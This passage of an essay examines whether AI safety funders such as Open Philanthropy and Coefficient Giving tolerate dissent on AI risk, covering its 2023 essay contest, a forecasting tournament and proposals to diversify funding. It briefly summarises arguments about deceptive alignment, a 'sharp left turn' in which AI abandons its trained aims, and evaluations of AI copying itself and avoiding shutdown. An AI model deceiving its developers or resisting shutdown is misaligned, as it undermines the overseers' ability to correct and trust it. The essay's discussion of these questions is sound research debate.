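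The judges disagreed widely. Open Philanthropy reported that their estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second. An entrant who answered 5% to the second question would have agreed with the least worried judge. The 5% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, so a judge who gave that answer and thought AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by then would put the overall chance of this kind of catastrophe at 3%.

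Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not tailor their entries to any one judge's beliefs. This precaution follows from Prendergast's theory of yes-men. But Open Philanthropy also disclosed the range of the panel's estimates and said that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views, so entrants could still make a good guess at what the judges believed.

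Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reported 135 submissions and six winning entries. Open Philanthropy awarded the full $225,000, according to its grant record, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*. There were two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

One of the first prizes went to the economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who looked at financial markets. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to soon make them much richer or kill them. Either belief, if widespread, should push up long-term inflation-adjusted interest rates. Rates were not high, so they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome in the next 30 years.

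Quintin Pope won the other for criticizing an analogy between AI and human evolution. Some pessimists expect AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly leap ahead and it stops following the aims its makers trained into it, much as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had prepared for. Pope replied that humans leapt ahead because they began to pass on what they had learned to later generations, which evolution could not do. AI developers face no similar bottleneck, so in his view the human case is no reason to expect the same leap.

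David Wheaton argued that deceptive alignment had less than a 1% chance of arising by default. He thought a model in training would probably understand what its makers wanted before it acquired long-term aims of its own, and so would have no reason to deceive them. A forum user had complained that critical posts on this subject attracted almost no serious comments. The contest at least led several people at Open Philanthropy to read one closely, and Wheaton won $37,500.

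Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for using broad classes of comparable events to derive starting estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's existence.

Alex Bates, who also won $25,000, wrote about uncertainty in forecasts that multiply several probabilities together. As a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. The average chance of each event is 50%, so the average risk of catastrophe is 12.5%. Yet the risk is about 8% or less in seven of the eight possible combinations, and about 73% in the other. We would then probably live in a fairly safe world, with some chance of a very dangerous one. An argument like this can change how a funder sees the risk without changing the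 average estimate.

A low probability estimate was not enough to win. One entry gave transformative AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, far below the 10% given by the least confident judge, and won no prize.

### How the judges and readers reacted

According to Schukraft, the judges sometimes rewarded an entry for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected, and a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's thinking, the contest's organiser replied that the organisation had no single view. He said the winning essays were naturally more sceptical than its staff because he had been looking for the best challenges to its outlook, but the essays had not collectively changed the judges' views very much.

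This is a little odd, since two thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs. But an essay can earn a good score by moving one judge from 20% to 17%, and six such essays on different subjects would barely change the panel's overall views. Staff who had thought about AI for years may also have already heard most of the arguments, or they may have been hard to persuade. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the organiser did not say which judges changed their views or by how much.

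One reader was upset for the opposite reason, because it seemed to them that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried just when the danger was most urgent. They asked the organiser to begin the announcement with what he had just said, or with a statement of Open Philanthropy's current views. Another reader had the same impression but assumed that the funder only wanted to reward good, original arguments.

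The complaint shows that a funder can lose some goodwill among people who already agree with it by paying dissenters who think the risk is lower. None of the six winning titles suggests an essay arguing that the danger was greater, although the most worried judge was at about 50%, which left plenty of room for one. Perhaps few people submitted such essays, or the judges had already read the arguments elsewhere. Either way, nearly all the evidence from the contest is about how Open Philanthropy treated low-estimate rather than high-estimate dissent.

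David Thorstad, the philosopher who blogs about his doubts about effective altruism, had raised a different objection when the contest opened. Commenting on the forum announcement, he asked for judges from outside Open Philanthropy. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily put no more than one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with established experts. He argued that like-minded judges were more likely to confirm what they already thought than to correct it.

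The organiser shared some of this worry. He expected most submissions to come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff, and accepted that judges might miss an excellent point from someone who wrote and argued in an unfamiliar way. But he wanted essays that would change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and an outside judge could not easily tell which ones did. Several readers agreed. One wrote that if a social conservative sat on the panel, an entrant might win with arguments that appealed to her but that Open Philanthropy did not find compelling.

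Thorstad replied that looking for arguments Open Philanthropy considers compelling is different from looking for arguments that are compelling. This distinction matters a good deal to whether researchers can speak freely, because a contest judged by the funder rewards dissent that the funder can recognise as good. A researcher whose objection seems foolish to the judges has no reason to be reassured when they reward six other people. The Future Fund had partly solved this problem with its panel of superforecasters, but the panel never got the chance to overrule anyone.

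At least two of the winning entries had authors who were already following Open Philanthropy's plans, though they may have disagreed strongly with the funder about AI. Halperin and Cohen both commented on the forum when Open Philanthropy announced in 2022 that it would hold a contest.

### Paying an institute to measure disagreement

Open Philanthropy gave its largest single award for dissent, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Nobody had entered the report in the contest, but Open Philanthropy considered it the best recent challenge to its view of AI, and Schukraft announced the award alongside the winners.

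The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular threats. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having different reasons to be trusted about the future, since the superforecasters had proved their accuracy only over short periods. Participants estimated the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

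The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other of much, even after months of discussion.

Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament specifically. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended two grants to the institute, worth $6.3 million over three years, for future research. The institute published the tournament's results in the summer of 2023, during the first year of that funding, with estimates far below those of Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy gave the institute its $75,000 award that autumn.

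This is better evidence of tolerance than the contest, because the institute stood to lose grants of $2.1 million a year, which a research organisation could not easily replace. But the institute's researchers were reporting other people's opinions. They did not have to say that they thought the risk was 0.38%, and the same report contained the experts' higher figures. Publishing a measurement is safer than defending a conclusion, roughly as a polling company can publish bad news for a politician who would resent hearing it from his staff.

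Later results gave Open Philanthropy no reason to trust one group over the other. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

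### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Open Philanthropy did pay for the institute's next study of the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in the spring of 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%.

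The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing on an online platform. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. A crux was a question whose answer, known by about 2030, would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

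Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

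At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. So the discussions probably accounted for even less of the movement than the medians suggest.

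Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the failure to converge, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Few of the 2030 questions helped explain it either. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups differed more in how they reasoned. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

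The funder had some influence on the study. Its staff recommended participants for the concerned group and reading for the sceptics. The sceptics also had to read a series of essays by Karnofsky, who was among those who commented on the report. The result was still inconvenient for the funder. After a median of 80 hours' work, much of it spent on the case for worrying, the sceptics still thought the risk about 170 times smaller than the concerned group did, and Rosenberg and colleagues reported this plainly.

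It was still easy to dissent in this study. Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone an alias in the report, so no sceptic had to defend 0.1% in public under her own name. The organisers had also recruited the sceptics because they were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are less likely than AI safety researchers to need a grant from an AI safety funder.

Their scepticism also threatened Open Philanthropy's grants less than one would expect from the numbers. Both groups thought that AI able to outperform people at most intellectual work would very probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the concerned group. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk by 2100 was too high. Many of them were making what *Doing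 EA Better* calls a shallow critique, because they disputed the size and timing of the risk but did not think that people should stop working on it.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for each group, one of the most informative signals about AI risk would be whether their own peers changed their minds. They thought this was probably because people expect their peers to change their minds for good reasons, and less because they want to conform. If so, a researcher who hides a change of mind withholds evidence her colleagues would have used, and they may go on deferring to an opinion she no longer holds.

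### The hundreds of dissenting grantees

In the 2024 exchange with Oliver Habryka, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, 2024). Some of them, he said, even disagreed that AI posed catastrophic risks. He linked to one example of this last group but gave no list or breakdown.

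It is unclear from this sentence how many of the hundreds doubt that AI could cause a global catastrophe; it could be a handful or all of them. The group includes anyone who disputes at least one fundamental premise of the work, which covers biological threats as well as AI. It could therefore include a researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, or one who thinks the funder is wrong about pandemics. It is also unclear whether these people had stated their disagreement publicly, or whether the funder knew about it when it approved their grants.

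A count of dissenters also needs a total to compare it with. Suppose Open Philanthropy had funded 2,000 people, and 300 of them (15%) rejected a basic premise of its work. If 15% of all the researchers it could have funded rejected the premise, there would be no sign of selection. If 45% did, dissenters would be far less common among the people it funded than in the field. Muehlhauser's statement would be true in both cases.

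A reader had made a similar argument to reassure Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp in the dispute over *Democratising Risk*. The reader argued that Open Philanthropy had supported dozens of organisations, which together employed perhaps hundreds of scholars, and that some of those scholars must have written things that contradicted its agenda. One of the two worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received steady grants, and it seemed inconceivable to the reader that a single paper would end them. The other worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database.

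The argument is sound but limited. Among hundreds of people there will be some dissenters, and the funder clearly did not try to find and exclude them. But a grant to an institute with 40 staff pays for the institute's work as a whole, and the funder may know little about what each employee believes. The second institute's absence from the database is not evidence of a penalty either, since an institute that never had a grant did not lose one for criticism.

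Muehlhauser also mentioned Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, as an example of the basic research that Open Philanthropy supported. Such research can raise or lower a funder's concern about AI, so paying for it shows some willingness to hear unwelcome results. That does not make Epoch a sceptical organisation, and the Forecasting Research Institute looked there, among other places, when it needed people who were concerned about AI.

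The payments to dissenters don't show whether Habryka's charge about criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz is true, because disputing whether AGI will arrive by 2043 does not embarrass a donor.

### What an invitation changes

A researcher who enters a funder's contest for the best challenge to its views takes little risk, because the funder has promised to reward criticism it might otherwise hold against her. She can't infer from this that she would be safe publishing the same essay outside a contest, in the month before her grant came up for renewal.

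The official rules also let Open Philanthropy disqualify any entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of the organization, its directors or its staff. Contest rules often contain language like this, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy ever used it. Still, an essay arguing that the risk from AI was tiny was clearly allowed, while one arguing that Open Philanthropy had therefore wasted its money, and should have known better, might have broken the rules. The researchers who described being afraid were mostly talking about criticism of the funder itself.

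Entrants could also keep their disagreement fairly private, because the forum announcement encouraged them to publish their essays but did not require it. They did have to give their full names, and the rules promised blind grading only in the first round, which merely removed entries that were not serious. The contest therefore tested whether people would tell the funder, under their own names, that it was wrong, which takes some courage. But Schukraft did not report how many of the 135 entries came from people living on AI safety grants, who were the only entrants with a grant to lose.

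At least one person in that position had entered the Future Fund's contest. Commenting on Schukraft's 2022 announcement, he said that he had a part-time grant for AI safety work and had written his entry in his own time, without cutting back on the work the grant paid for. He thought it extremely unlikely that he would have written it without a prize. Prizes can therefore bring out arguments that nobody would otherwise have made. With a different prize, he had also been tempted to withhold information to make his entry look more original, though he resisted.

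The $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to a reward for uninvited dissent. Open Philanthropy had not specifically paid for the tournament, and the report was not a contest entry. But the award came from people who were then running a public effort to find challenges to the funder's view of AI. A similar award made outside such an effort would be more reassuring.

### Prizes, salaries and the size of the budget

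Open Philanthropy's contest awarded $225,000 across 135 entries, an average of about $1,700 each. That is much less than the $10,800 a researcher expected to lose in the earlier example. If she believed that speaking carried a 3% risk to her grant, entering would not have been worth that risk unless she thought her essay was far better than average or cared about being heard. The three economists who shared a first prize got less than $17,000 each.

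A prize is a single payment for an argument already made, while a salary has to be renewed over years in which the recipient may say many things the funder dislikes. Wheaton's $37,500 prize therefore does not show that Open Philanthropy would have supported a career spent arguing that deceptive alignment is unlikely. Better evidence would be a named sceptic who received a research grant, published low estimates of the risk while it lasted, and then received another grant.

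The Forecasting Research Institute is the only recipient here that clearly got money from Open Philanthropy more than once, with two grants in 2022 and an award in 2023. It is a useful case because it kept producing results that did not support its funder's view. But the institute measures opinion, so its work would have been just as valuable to Open Philanthropy if its forecasters had been very worried about AI risk.

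The prizes were small compared with the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave for technical safety research in 2024. The $225,000 for the contest winners was about 0.5% of that sum, and adding the institute's award brings the total to about 0.65%. The institute's grants were larger, at $2.1 million a year, or nearly 5% of the same sum.

Someone choosing a career in 2023 could see one contest for sceptics, with six winning entries, and a much larger supply of grants for work that assumed the danger was serious. People in the field could therefore expect to earn a living more easily from the second kind of work. The small sums for dissent do not prove that the interest in it was insincere, since an essay takes far less money to write than a laboratory takes to run, and a good argument could redirect millions of dollars at a cost of $50,000.

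### How much suspicion the payments remove

These cases rule out a blanket penalty for publicly putting AI risk well below Open Philanthropy's own estimates. The funder advertised for low estimates, rewarded Wheaton and Pope, and gave the institute $75,000 for publishing the superforecasters' figures.

Such contests do less to rule out a penalty for uninvited dissent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a funder penalizes it. Such a funder might still hold a contest, because it wants good arguments on its own terms or likes to appear open-minded. If the observer thinks it is two thirds as likely as a tolerant funder to hold one, the contest should lower her estimate from 20% to about 14%. This change is modest, so she would be right to want other evidence.

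The payments also do not show that researchers felt free to speak, because people remained afraid while funders were inviting them to disagree. In 2021, replying to Cremer's post *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, a grantmaker assured the two that such criticism would not count as a "black mark" in any funding decision he made. He wrote that he was saying so publicly to make others less worried about retaliation. The next year the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for changing its mind. People were still afraid in 2023, when *Doing EA Better* and the employee's statement from a burner account appeared, although Open Philanthropy's contest had been announced or under way for much of the time in between.

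Their fear may have been exaggerated, but they could reasonably discount what they saw. The grantmaker could speak only for his own decisions. The contest protected entrants for one essay on one of two questions. A junior researcher had no comparable promise about what would happen if she said the same thing at a conference or in a newspaper.

Even when a funder treats its critics well, selection can still limit which views it hears. The organiser expected most entries to come from people who already shared Open Philanthropy's outlook, and he had no way to make others apply. A machine-learning researcher who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to read the Effective Altruism Forum, and even less to spend a month writing for judges who all think the chance of catastrophe after AGI is at least 5%. She loses nothing by not entering and isn't staying away out of fear, but the funder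 still doesn't hear from her.

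## Ways to make disagreement cheaper

The expected cost of speaking is p × (1 − q) × V, where p is the chance of a penalty, q the chance that another funder replaces the lost grant, and V the grant's value. In the earlier example, raising q from one in five to four in five cut a researcher's expected loss from $10,800 to $2,700. A promise of tolerance could have the same effect only if it lowered her estimate of p from 3% to 0.75%. She can more easily check that a second funder exists than that a promise is sincere, so adding funders is probably a better remedy than asking the existing one to reassure people.

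### One large funder or two

Jack Lewars, the adviser who has heard organisations ask what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea, would rather see two Coefficient Givings of the present size in 2027 than one twice as big. The total money would be the same, but a grantee that one funder turned down could apply to the other, so q would be higher.

He has other reasons too. An organisation's survival can depend almost entirely on one programme officer's decision. Officers have blind spots, and he thinks people in separate organisations correct for these better than colleagues in one office do. A single funder is unlikely to be good at both $100,000 grants and $100 million grants, which need different speeds and risk tolerances. If the funder loses its money or reputation, all its grantees suffer at once.

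Lewars also doubts that existing organisations could spend the money that may soon arrive from AI companies' shareholders, because he doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. Coefficient Giving has already exceeded that limit in AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, shows that year's commitments on course to reach nearly three times the 2025 total, with $352 million in August alone. The funder did this partly by simplifying approval, so that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Its growth weakens Lewars's argument about growth limits, but the simpler approval strengthens his argument about individual officers, since a researcher whom either of those two people distrusts has few others to persuade.

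### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection Lewars considers is that more funders means more chances for one of them to pay for something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each may misjudge its value, a harmful action will happen if just one of them wrongly thinks it good. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the 1850s. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting little harm, and the rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

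Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and that their errors are independent. With n funders, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Suppose also that each funder has a 20% chance of backing a good researcher with an unpopular estimate of AI risk. The table gives the chances that the project and the researcher get funded when any funder can act alone, and when all follow a majority vote.

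| Number of funders | Harmful project, acting alone | Harmful project, majority vote | Dissenter, acting alone | Dissenter, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 67% | 6% |
| 13 | 75% | 0.01% | 95% | 0.7% |

Lewars replies that the unilateralist's curse is an argument for having a handful of professional funders instead of hundreds, and that fewer than fifteen are likely to reach Coefficient Giving's size. But most of the added risk comes with the first dozen extra funders. Going from one funder to thirteen raises the chance of a harmful grant by 65 percentage points, and going from thirteen to a hundred could add only 25 more. He is right that a lone funder can also make a terrible decision, but a second funder can't stop the first from making it.

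His better reply is that funders can compare notes, whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He adds, not quite correctly, that none of the remedies in the original paper is to empower a single decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting one member of the group decide, such as the tallest, and calculate that this removes much of the loss. They find the rule unattractive because nothing protects the group from the tallest person's errors, and they think a majority vote is more promising. Their paper therefore gives little support to a single dominant funder.

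But majority voting would be bad for dissenters. With five funders, it cuts the chance of a harmful grant from 41% to under 1%, but it also cuts a dissenter's chance of being funded from 67% to 6%. A researcher with an unpopular view needs one funder willing to ignore the rest, which is the behavior that the unilateralist's curse makes risky. Sharing information has a similar drawback if funders pass on their opinions of people along with facts about projects.

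Funders could defer to one another on work that might do irreversible harm, such as publishing a method for building a dangerous system, and decide alone on everything else. That would include estimates of AI risk, since other researchers can answer even a mistaken estimate in print. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress seems to have come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up. They also show that a funder who knows about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it without consulting anyone, by demanding stronger evidence before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* likewise objects to the claim that the curse affects every group of independent agents.

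In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tried a milder form of consultation, asking nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, according to Manifund. Four of the nine are named, and one of them, FAR.AI, lists SFF among its main supporters. An applicant with views SFF may not welcome might reasonably wonder how freely members it funds can advise it.

### The same people in new offices

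A second funder adds little to q if its staff think like the first funder's. Lewars accepts that new foundations may hire from the same small pool or poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, but he answers that there is plenty of talent elsewhere because about 260,000 aid professionals have recently lost their jobs. That is a good answer for global health, but few aid workers can judge a proposal on deceptive AI models, and the new AI safety funders have mostly turned to familiar people. Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and both now evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, so a researcher who applies to all three funders could be assessed by the same few people.

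Separate organisations also duplicate work. Two of them may investigate the same applicant or unknowingly fund the same project. Lewars concedes that newcomers would probably choose worse grants at first, but argues that the long-term benefits justify this. That argument is weaker if powerful AI arrives soon. Coefficient Giving thinks it could arrive within a few years, and a funder that takes five years to become competent might then be too late. But Coefficient Giving also says its work is limited mainly by staff time, so a second team would not simply repeat what the first was already going to do.

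Funders grow slowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed about $2 million in its first round in 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and first passed $60 million in a year in 2026. Lewars would prefer donors to expand middle-sized funders, which already have staff and a track record, rather than create huge new ones. This would shorten the wait, but it would also preserve the overlap in personnel.

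An existing fund can also try to separate from its backer, as EA Funds did in August 2023. EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy had covered all its operating costs and a substantial part of the budgets of two of its funds. In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp (2023) explained that the chairs of both funds had joined Open Philanthropy's staff and would now step down. Open Philanthropy would match donations to each fund at two to one, up to $3.5 million, for six months. If that meant two dollars from Open Philanthropy for each dollar from other donors, most of the money raised through the match would still come from Open Philanthropy.

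An independent fund is of little use to researchers if it can't pay them. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and the fund closed the next year. Its managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals and policy-related work, so a loss of funding may not be the whole explanation.

### Small rivals and a credible threat to leave

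Hirschman argued that a lazy monopoly welcomes a small competitor that takes away its most troublesome customers. A small second funder could relieve Coefficient Giving of criticism in the same way. If the angriest critics can get funding elsewhere, they have less reason to argue with Coefficient Giving's staff, and the remaining grantees still can't leave. A rival able to replace Coefficient Giving's grants would have the opposite effect, because even a contented grantee could credibly threaten to leave.

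The other funders in 2026 look more like small competitors to Coefficient Giving. Six of them accept general applications, and Manifund expects those six to give about $142 million in total this year, a seventh of what Coefficient Giving plans to give for AI safety. About $34 million of the six funders' total is Moskovitz's own money. Replacing just two of Coefficient Giving's grants, Redwood's and a new one to Epoch AI of $68 million over three years, would cost about $58 million a year, or about 40% of that total.

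The small rivals also seem to attract the critics Hirschman had in mind. People who want to halt AI development can apply to SFF or Lightcone Commons, while organisations with large budgets and more moderate public positions mostly stay with Coefficient Giving. So Coefficient Giving's staff may hear less from their harshest critics, but the public loses much less because those critics can still publish. People who rely on the field's estimates of AI risk are therefore better off with a lazy monopoly that has small rivals than with a monopoly that has none.

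Grantees have one new source of leverage. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder that is short of good researchers would mind losing one, even if the researcher's only alternatives were a smaller grant or a company job. This leverage should help people with a strong record more than newcomers, whom the funder can replace more easily.

### Money from AI companies' shareholders

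Only the fortunes made in AI are large enough to soon create a rival the size of Coefficient Giving. TNW reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would release about $37 billion.

Much of the new money may not create a separate funder. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main vehicles for this wealth. If that is right, and the Foundation stays closed to applications from safety researchers, funding could multiply while q barely changes.

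Donors who set up their own foundations would raise q, but TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on what AI companies are worth. If share prices halved, many funders might cut their grants at once, and a researcher who lost one would struggle to replace it. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares also has a financial reason to dislike the conclusion that Anthropic should stop, but not to dislike a low estimate of the risk. So this money could make it harder for researchers to dissent by giving a high estimate, particularly if they also call for strict regulation.

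DeVaan, who studies giving by the very rich, put the general objection bluntly: "The fox can’t guard the henhouse" (Fortune (2026)). She wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly and do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Public money would be another source of q, although governments can also make researchers cautious, as the American economists who avoided flagged words show.

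Two dependent funders can still be better than one if they are sensitive about different things. A researcher who has annoyed Moskovitz could go to an Anthropic founder, and one who has attacked Anthropic could go to Moskovitz. This stops working if the founder's money passes through Coefficient Giving. The founder's interest in Anthropic becomes less of a problem after they sell their shares.

### Many independent grantmakers

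Regranting gives individuals their own budgets and lets them choose grants without a committee. It raises q because an applicant needs only one of them to say yes. SFF has about 40 regrantors, called Speculators, with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. If each had an independent 3% chance of backing a particular dissenter, she would have a 70% chance of finding at least one supporter. Manifund's regrantors also decide alone, and Lightcone Commons lets invited grantors pay a project immediately and be reimbursed from the next round.

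This works best for small grants. Replacing the $450,000 grant in the example would take one Speculator's entire budget. Zoe Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, was glad that FTX had tried regranting, but as far as she knew, nobody had collected data or set up a way to measure how well it worked.

The organisation behind the money may also overrule its evaluators. In September 2026 the head of the company that runs SFF's rounds said it had not gone ahead with some applications its evaluators recommended. The next month SFF publicly withdrew a recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund does not report what he said, so this is not evidence that he was penalised for an estimate of AI risk. It does clearly show that one of the alternatives to Coefficient Giving withdrew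 support because of someone's speech.

### Grants that survive an argument

SFF withdrew only money it had not yet paid, and Wentworth had already received an earlier Speculation Grant. A funder could protect researchers by committing several years of money at the start and agreeing not to withdraw it over their opinions, which would reduce p to zero for the length of the grant. Suppose a researcher is awarded $450,000 over three years, in equal payments, and speaks out after the first. If the funder can cancel the remaining $300,000, her expected loss is $7,200, with p at the usual 3% and a one-in-five chance of replacing the money. If the funder can't cancel, her expected loss is zero until the grant comes up for renewal.

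Some of Coefficient Giving's grants already run for several years, including a two-year grant to Redwood and a three-year grant to Epoch. Coefficient Giving presents these as a way to help the two organisations grow and doesn't mention protecting anyone's freedom to disagree. Long grants also make renewal more frightening because more money depends on one decision, and a grantee in her last six months may be as cautious as someone on a yearly grant. Two overlapping grants from different funders would spread the risk.

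The funder gives up the power to correct a mistake quickly. It would have to keep the right to stop paying for fraud or work that nobody is doing, and it could be tempted to stretch those exceptions. A clause about opinions also can't stop an honest officer from deciding at renewal that someone with such odd views must be a poor researcher.

### MacAskill's offer and Cremer's list

When Cremer described the pressure on her and Luke Kemp in 2021, Will MacAskill offered to fund or otherwise help people who wanted to write thorough criticism of effective altruism's ideas or the practical conclusions its members draw from them. He said he would try to consider suggestions, or pass them on, by the end of January. The offer would have raised B, what a critic gains by speaking, but it didn't protect someone who lived on an ordinary grant from another funder.

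Cremer responded to such offers with *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of changes she circulated among funders. She was fairly sure about some of them:

- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers;
- detailed reporting of funding sources and of grantmakers' conflicts of interest;
- a 50% cut, within five years, in each institution's reliance on effective altruist funders;
- collective funding decisions within five years, after small experiments with different voting methods;
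- a yearly forum where members vote on their worries and a central organisation promises in advance to address the top ones.

She was less sure about others, including a foundation to investigate effective altruist institutions and other philanthropies. Its own donors would fund it, but its minimum budget would rise with the movement's other funding. A minimum of 1% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money for 2026 would be about $10 million a year, more than 40 times the prize money shared by the winners of its 2023 essay contest. Critics could then make a living from criticism, which a prize does not allow. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as critical work, and if the main funder decided, it could fill the quota with critiques it already liked.

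The list had little direct effect. Cremer writes that after meeting MacAskill she sent him concrete steps for collecting data and testing decentralised funding, and offered to advise whoever led the work. He replied that he was busy and would forward it to his team, and she heard nothing more. After FTX collapsed, she says, he wrote publicly that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. Her account mentions no grant for criticism resulting from his offer. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy later ran their prize contests, but those paid for arguments about AI and did not change how funding was structured.

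Some of what she wanted has happened anyway, as regranting has spread and more organisations have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and a fund backed by an association of AI companies among its supporters. This is real diversification, but we can't tell from the list whether FAR.AI could survive without its largest funder, and one of the alternative sources of money is the industry it studies.

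Collective funding decisions are a less promising way to protect people who voice unpopular estimates of AI risk. They would reduce any one donor's power to punish a critic, but a majority of voters can dislike an opinion as much as a donor can. Cremer answers sceptics by citing political scientists who argue that diverse groups reason well together. Her idea of including randomly chosen members and outside experts would help if they thought differently from the existing grantmakers.

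### Hidden names and published reasons

Anonymity lowers p because a funder can't penalise someone it can't identify. It usually lowers B too, since readers have little reason to trust an unsigned estimate of AI risk, and pseudonymous critics can't easily check their facts with the people they criticise. A third party could restore some of that trust by verifying who the respondents are and publishing only totals, such as how many grantees with five years' experience in technical safety put the risk below 1%. The third party would need its own funder, preferably one the respondents don't depend on.

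Evaluators can also stay anonymous, as three of SFF's twelve did in 2025 and two of twelve did in 2026. An anonymous evaluator can support an unpopular researcher without damaging her own standing, but applicants can't check her for conflicts of interest.

A funder could also publish its reasons for refusing applications. This would lower researchers' estimates of p if they are more afraid than they need to be, and give outsiders evidence if the fear is justified. Moskovitz objected that people used such information to attack him. Applicants have a reason to object too, because a public refusal for poor judgement could put off every other funder and so lower q.

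A funder could instead privately tell each applicant the reason for its decision and publish only the totals. The organisers of grantmaking.ai did part of this for their first round. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, the organisers screened out 143, and 33 received money. At least 58 applicants were therefore endorsed by a reviewer but received no money. An applicant who learns she was one of them has much less reason to suspect that she was rejected for her opinions.
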